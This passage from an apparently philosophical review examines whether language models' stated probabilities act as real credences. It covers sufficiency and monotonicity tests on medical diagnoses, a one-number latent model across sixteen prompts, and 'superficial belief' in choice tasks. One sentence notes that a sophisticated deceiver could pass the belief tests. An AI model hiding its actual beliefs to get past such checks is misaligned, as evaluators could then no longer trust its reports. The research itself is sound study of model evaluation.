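must never fall. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. A model that chooses these 10%, 30% and 60% of the time at a stated probability of 0.2 has a sum of 0.25. If it chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time at 0.6, the sum is 0.65, as the condition requires. Since nobody knows the real values of d, Yamin and colleagues search for any values that would make the sum rise.

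Their main theorem links these conditions to agents that only roughly maximise expected utility. Such an agent chooses its action probabilities q to make

Σ_a q_a × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

as large as possible, where C is a convex penalty that can represent randomness, caution or the pull of a default policy. If sufficiency and monotonicity both hold, there is a possible agent of this kind that really has the stated probabilities as its beliefs and whose statements, choices and outcomes would show exactly the same pattern as the model's. If either condition fails, there is no such agent.

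Sufficiency follows because the details of a case can affect this agent's choice only through its belief, so any variation in its choices among cases with the same belief is due to chance. The argument requires that the agent's utilities depend only on the action and the outcome. If the agent could value a diagnosis differently for each patient, we could explain any pattern of choices by its utilities, without mentioning beliefs.

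Passing both tests does not prove that the model has the stated belief. A model that made the same choice in every case would pass trivially, and Yamin and colleagues add that a sophisticated enough deceiver could too.

They applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying babies. They used GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the failure, they predicted each diagnosis first from the stated probability alone and then with the model's action added. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three. Averaged across models, the reduction was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Several of the individual reductions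 were too small to distinguish from zero.

Monotonicity did better, clearly holding in nine combinations and clearly failing in one, Llama on fever. The other six were compatible with choices that sometimes fail to shift when they should but never shift in the wrong direction.

Calibrating the stated probabilities did not restore sufficiency. Recalibration might replace every 0.3 with 0.35, but patients who shared a number before would still share one afterwards, and the model's decisions would still differ between them. The doctor in the new town shows that choices can also satisfy both conditions when the probabilities are miscalibrated. If she gives 0.6 to every patient with the rash and 0.1 to every patient without it, and treats exactly those with the rash, her choices satisfy both conditions even though her 0.6 is three times the actual rate.

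Yamin and colleagues tested coherence by checking whether a model's probability of a disease equalled its average probability after learning one more fact about the patient, with each possible version of the fact weighted by how likely the model thought it was. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this coherence test.

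Noise in the stated probabilities, rather than hidden knowledge, could explain a failure of sufficiency. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a model has a stable credence but reports it with that much error, its choice, which depends on the credence, will carry information that the report has lost. The test rejects the claim that a particular stated number is the credence, but some other number could still be the credence.

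### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy indicator of a single hidden quantity z between 0 and 1. They then test whether z can predict held-out answers.

They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case, asking for a numerical probability in one, a rating on a five-step scale in two, and a yes/no decision in 13. Twelve of the yes/no prompts formed matching sets of three. In one set, for instance, they told the model in the first prompt to act if the probability was above one third, and in the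 second that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, they offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. Someone who maximises the expected score should act above the same probability in all three.

For a yes/no decision j, their formula is

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z, with β_j above 0.

Suppose β is 2 and α is set so that the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 1/3. It then says yes 80% of the time when z is 0.5 and 20% of the time when z is 0.2. The formula is deliberately rigid because a flexible enough one could reduce any behaviour to a single number.

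Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others, inferring z from one set of answers and predicting the rest. For the most capable of nine models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable, and the fit broadly improved with general capability. For the best models, the predictions were also accurate for a subject and a style of decision not used in the fitting. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement, which counts against the suggestion that these models use one quantity when they state a probability and a different one when they act.

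The best models' stated probability was also a good measure of z. On its own, it had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This fits with Yamin and colleagues' finding that failures of sufficiency were smaller in stronger models.

Weaker models often answered the matching prompts differently, for example by requiring a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder argue that even these models can have degrees of belief, since their choices in every framing rise and fall with the same z. But the models lack a consistent scale. They rank cases in much the same order across framings, but a given level of confidence corresponds to different odds.

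Their results also make it harder to speak of "the model's credence". They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The stated probability therefore often depends on the particular reasoning as well as on the model, much as a person's credence may change while she thinks a question through.

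### Prediction without belief

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A clerk could, for example, look up each patient's risk in a printed table and answer 16 questions by applying the instructions to that figure. One number would predict all his answers almost perfectly, but if he thought the table worthless, that number would not be his own credence.

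An interpretationist can reply that the clerk's behavior outside the office reveals what he really believes, for instance if he ignores the table when his own child is ill. This is a good reply about the clerk, and it points to a gap in the existing tests, which use single decisions about imaginary stakes. Many of their prompts also state the rule the model should apply. Nobody has yet shown that the same number would predict what a model does over a long task in which it has to decide for itself whether a question is worth checking.

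Experiments on a different kind of choice give the sceptic more support. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for safety, efficacy and two other attributes. They fitted a weighted sum of the ratings to each model's choices. This sum predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute that the model named as most important mattered most in the sum only about 61% of the time. The fitted sum may be wrong about some cases. Still, a formula can predict a model's choices well even when the model's own account of them often differs from the formula. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief". An interpretationist may be content with that, whereas a mentalist will want evidence that something inside the model plays the role of the fitted sum. Altering the model's internal activity,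 as Herrmann and Levinstein suggest, would test this more directly.

In their experiments on decisions, Yamin and colleagues also tested the theorem about sufficiency and monotonicity only on yes/no diagnoses, although it covers more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, one number fixes the whole distribution, so a single hidden quantity is much more likely to account for a system's choices. With three diseases, the system needs at least two numbers, and its choices should also reflect what those numbers imply once a test has ruled one disease out. Success on yes/no diagnoses is therefore evidence that a system has credences in single propositions, but not that it has a whole credal state.

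### What calibration adds

Smolin and Wilder had to give z a scale, so they assumed that the model's stated probabilities equal z on average. That step doesn't use how often the event happens. Suppose two models each give a group of patients a 0.9 probability of having kidney disease and 0.1 of not having it, and each pays up to $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if a patient has it. In the first model's group, 90% of the patients have the disease, and in the second's, 60% do. Both models could pass every test of coherence and use. Sufficiency does involve outcomes, but only to check whether the action adds information beyond the stated probability.

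If either model has a credence of 0.9, both do. Calibration shows which model's credence is reliable, since the first breaks even on its tickets and the second loses an average of $0.30 on each. Calibration connects the scale a system uses to weigh its options with how often things happen. Van Fraassen compares its role in judging opinions to the role of truth in judging theories.

Comparing the numbers with outcomes can also help establish what they measure. A single quantity might determine all 16 answers about a patient but measure only how ill the patient seems, or how doctors usually respond to such a description. If the number still matches the frequency of kidney disease in a sample where many patients look ill without having the disease, or have it without looking ill, these other explanations become much less plausible.
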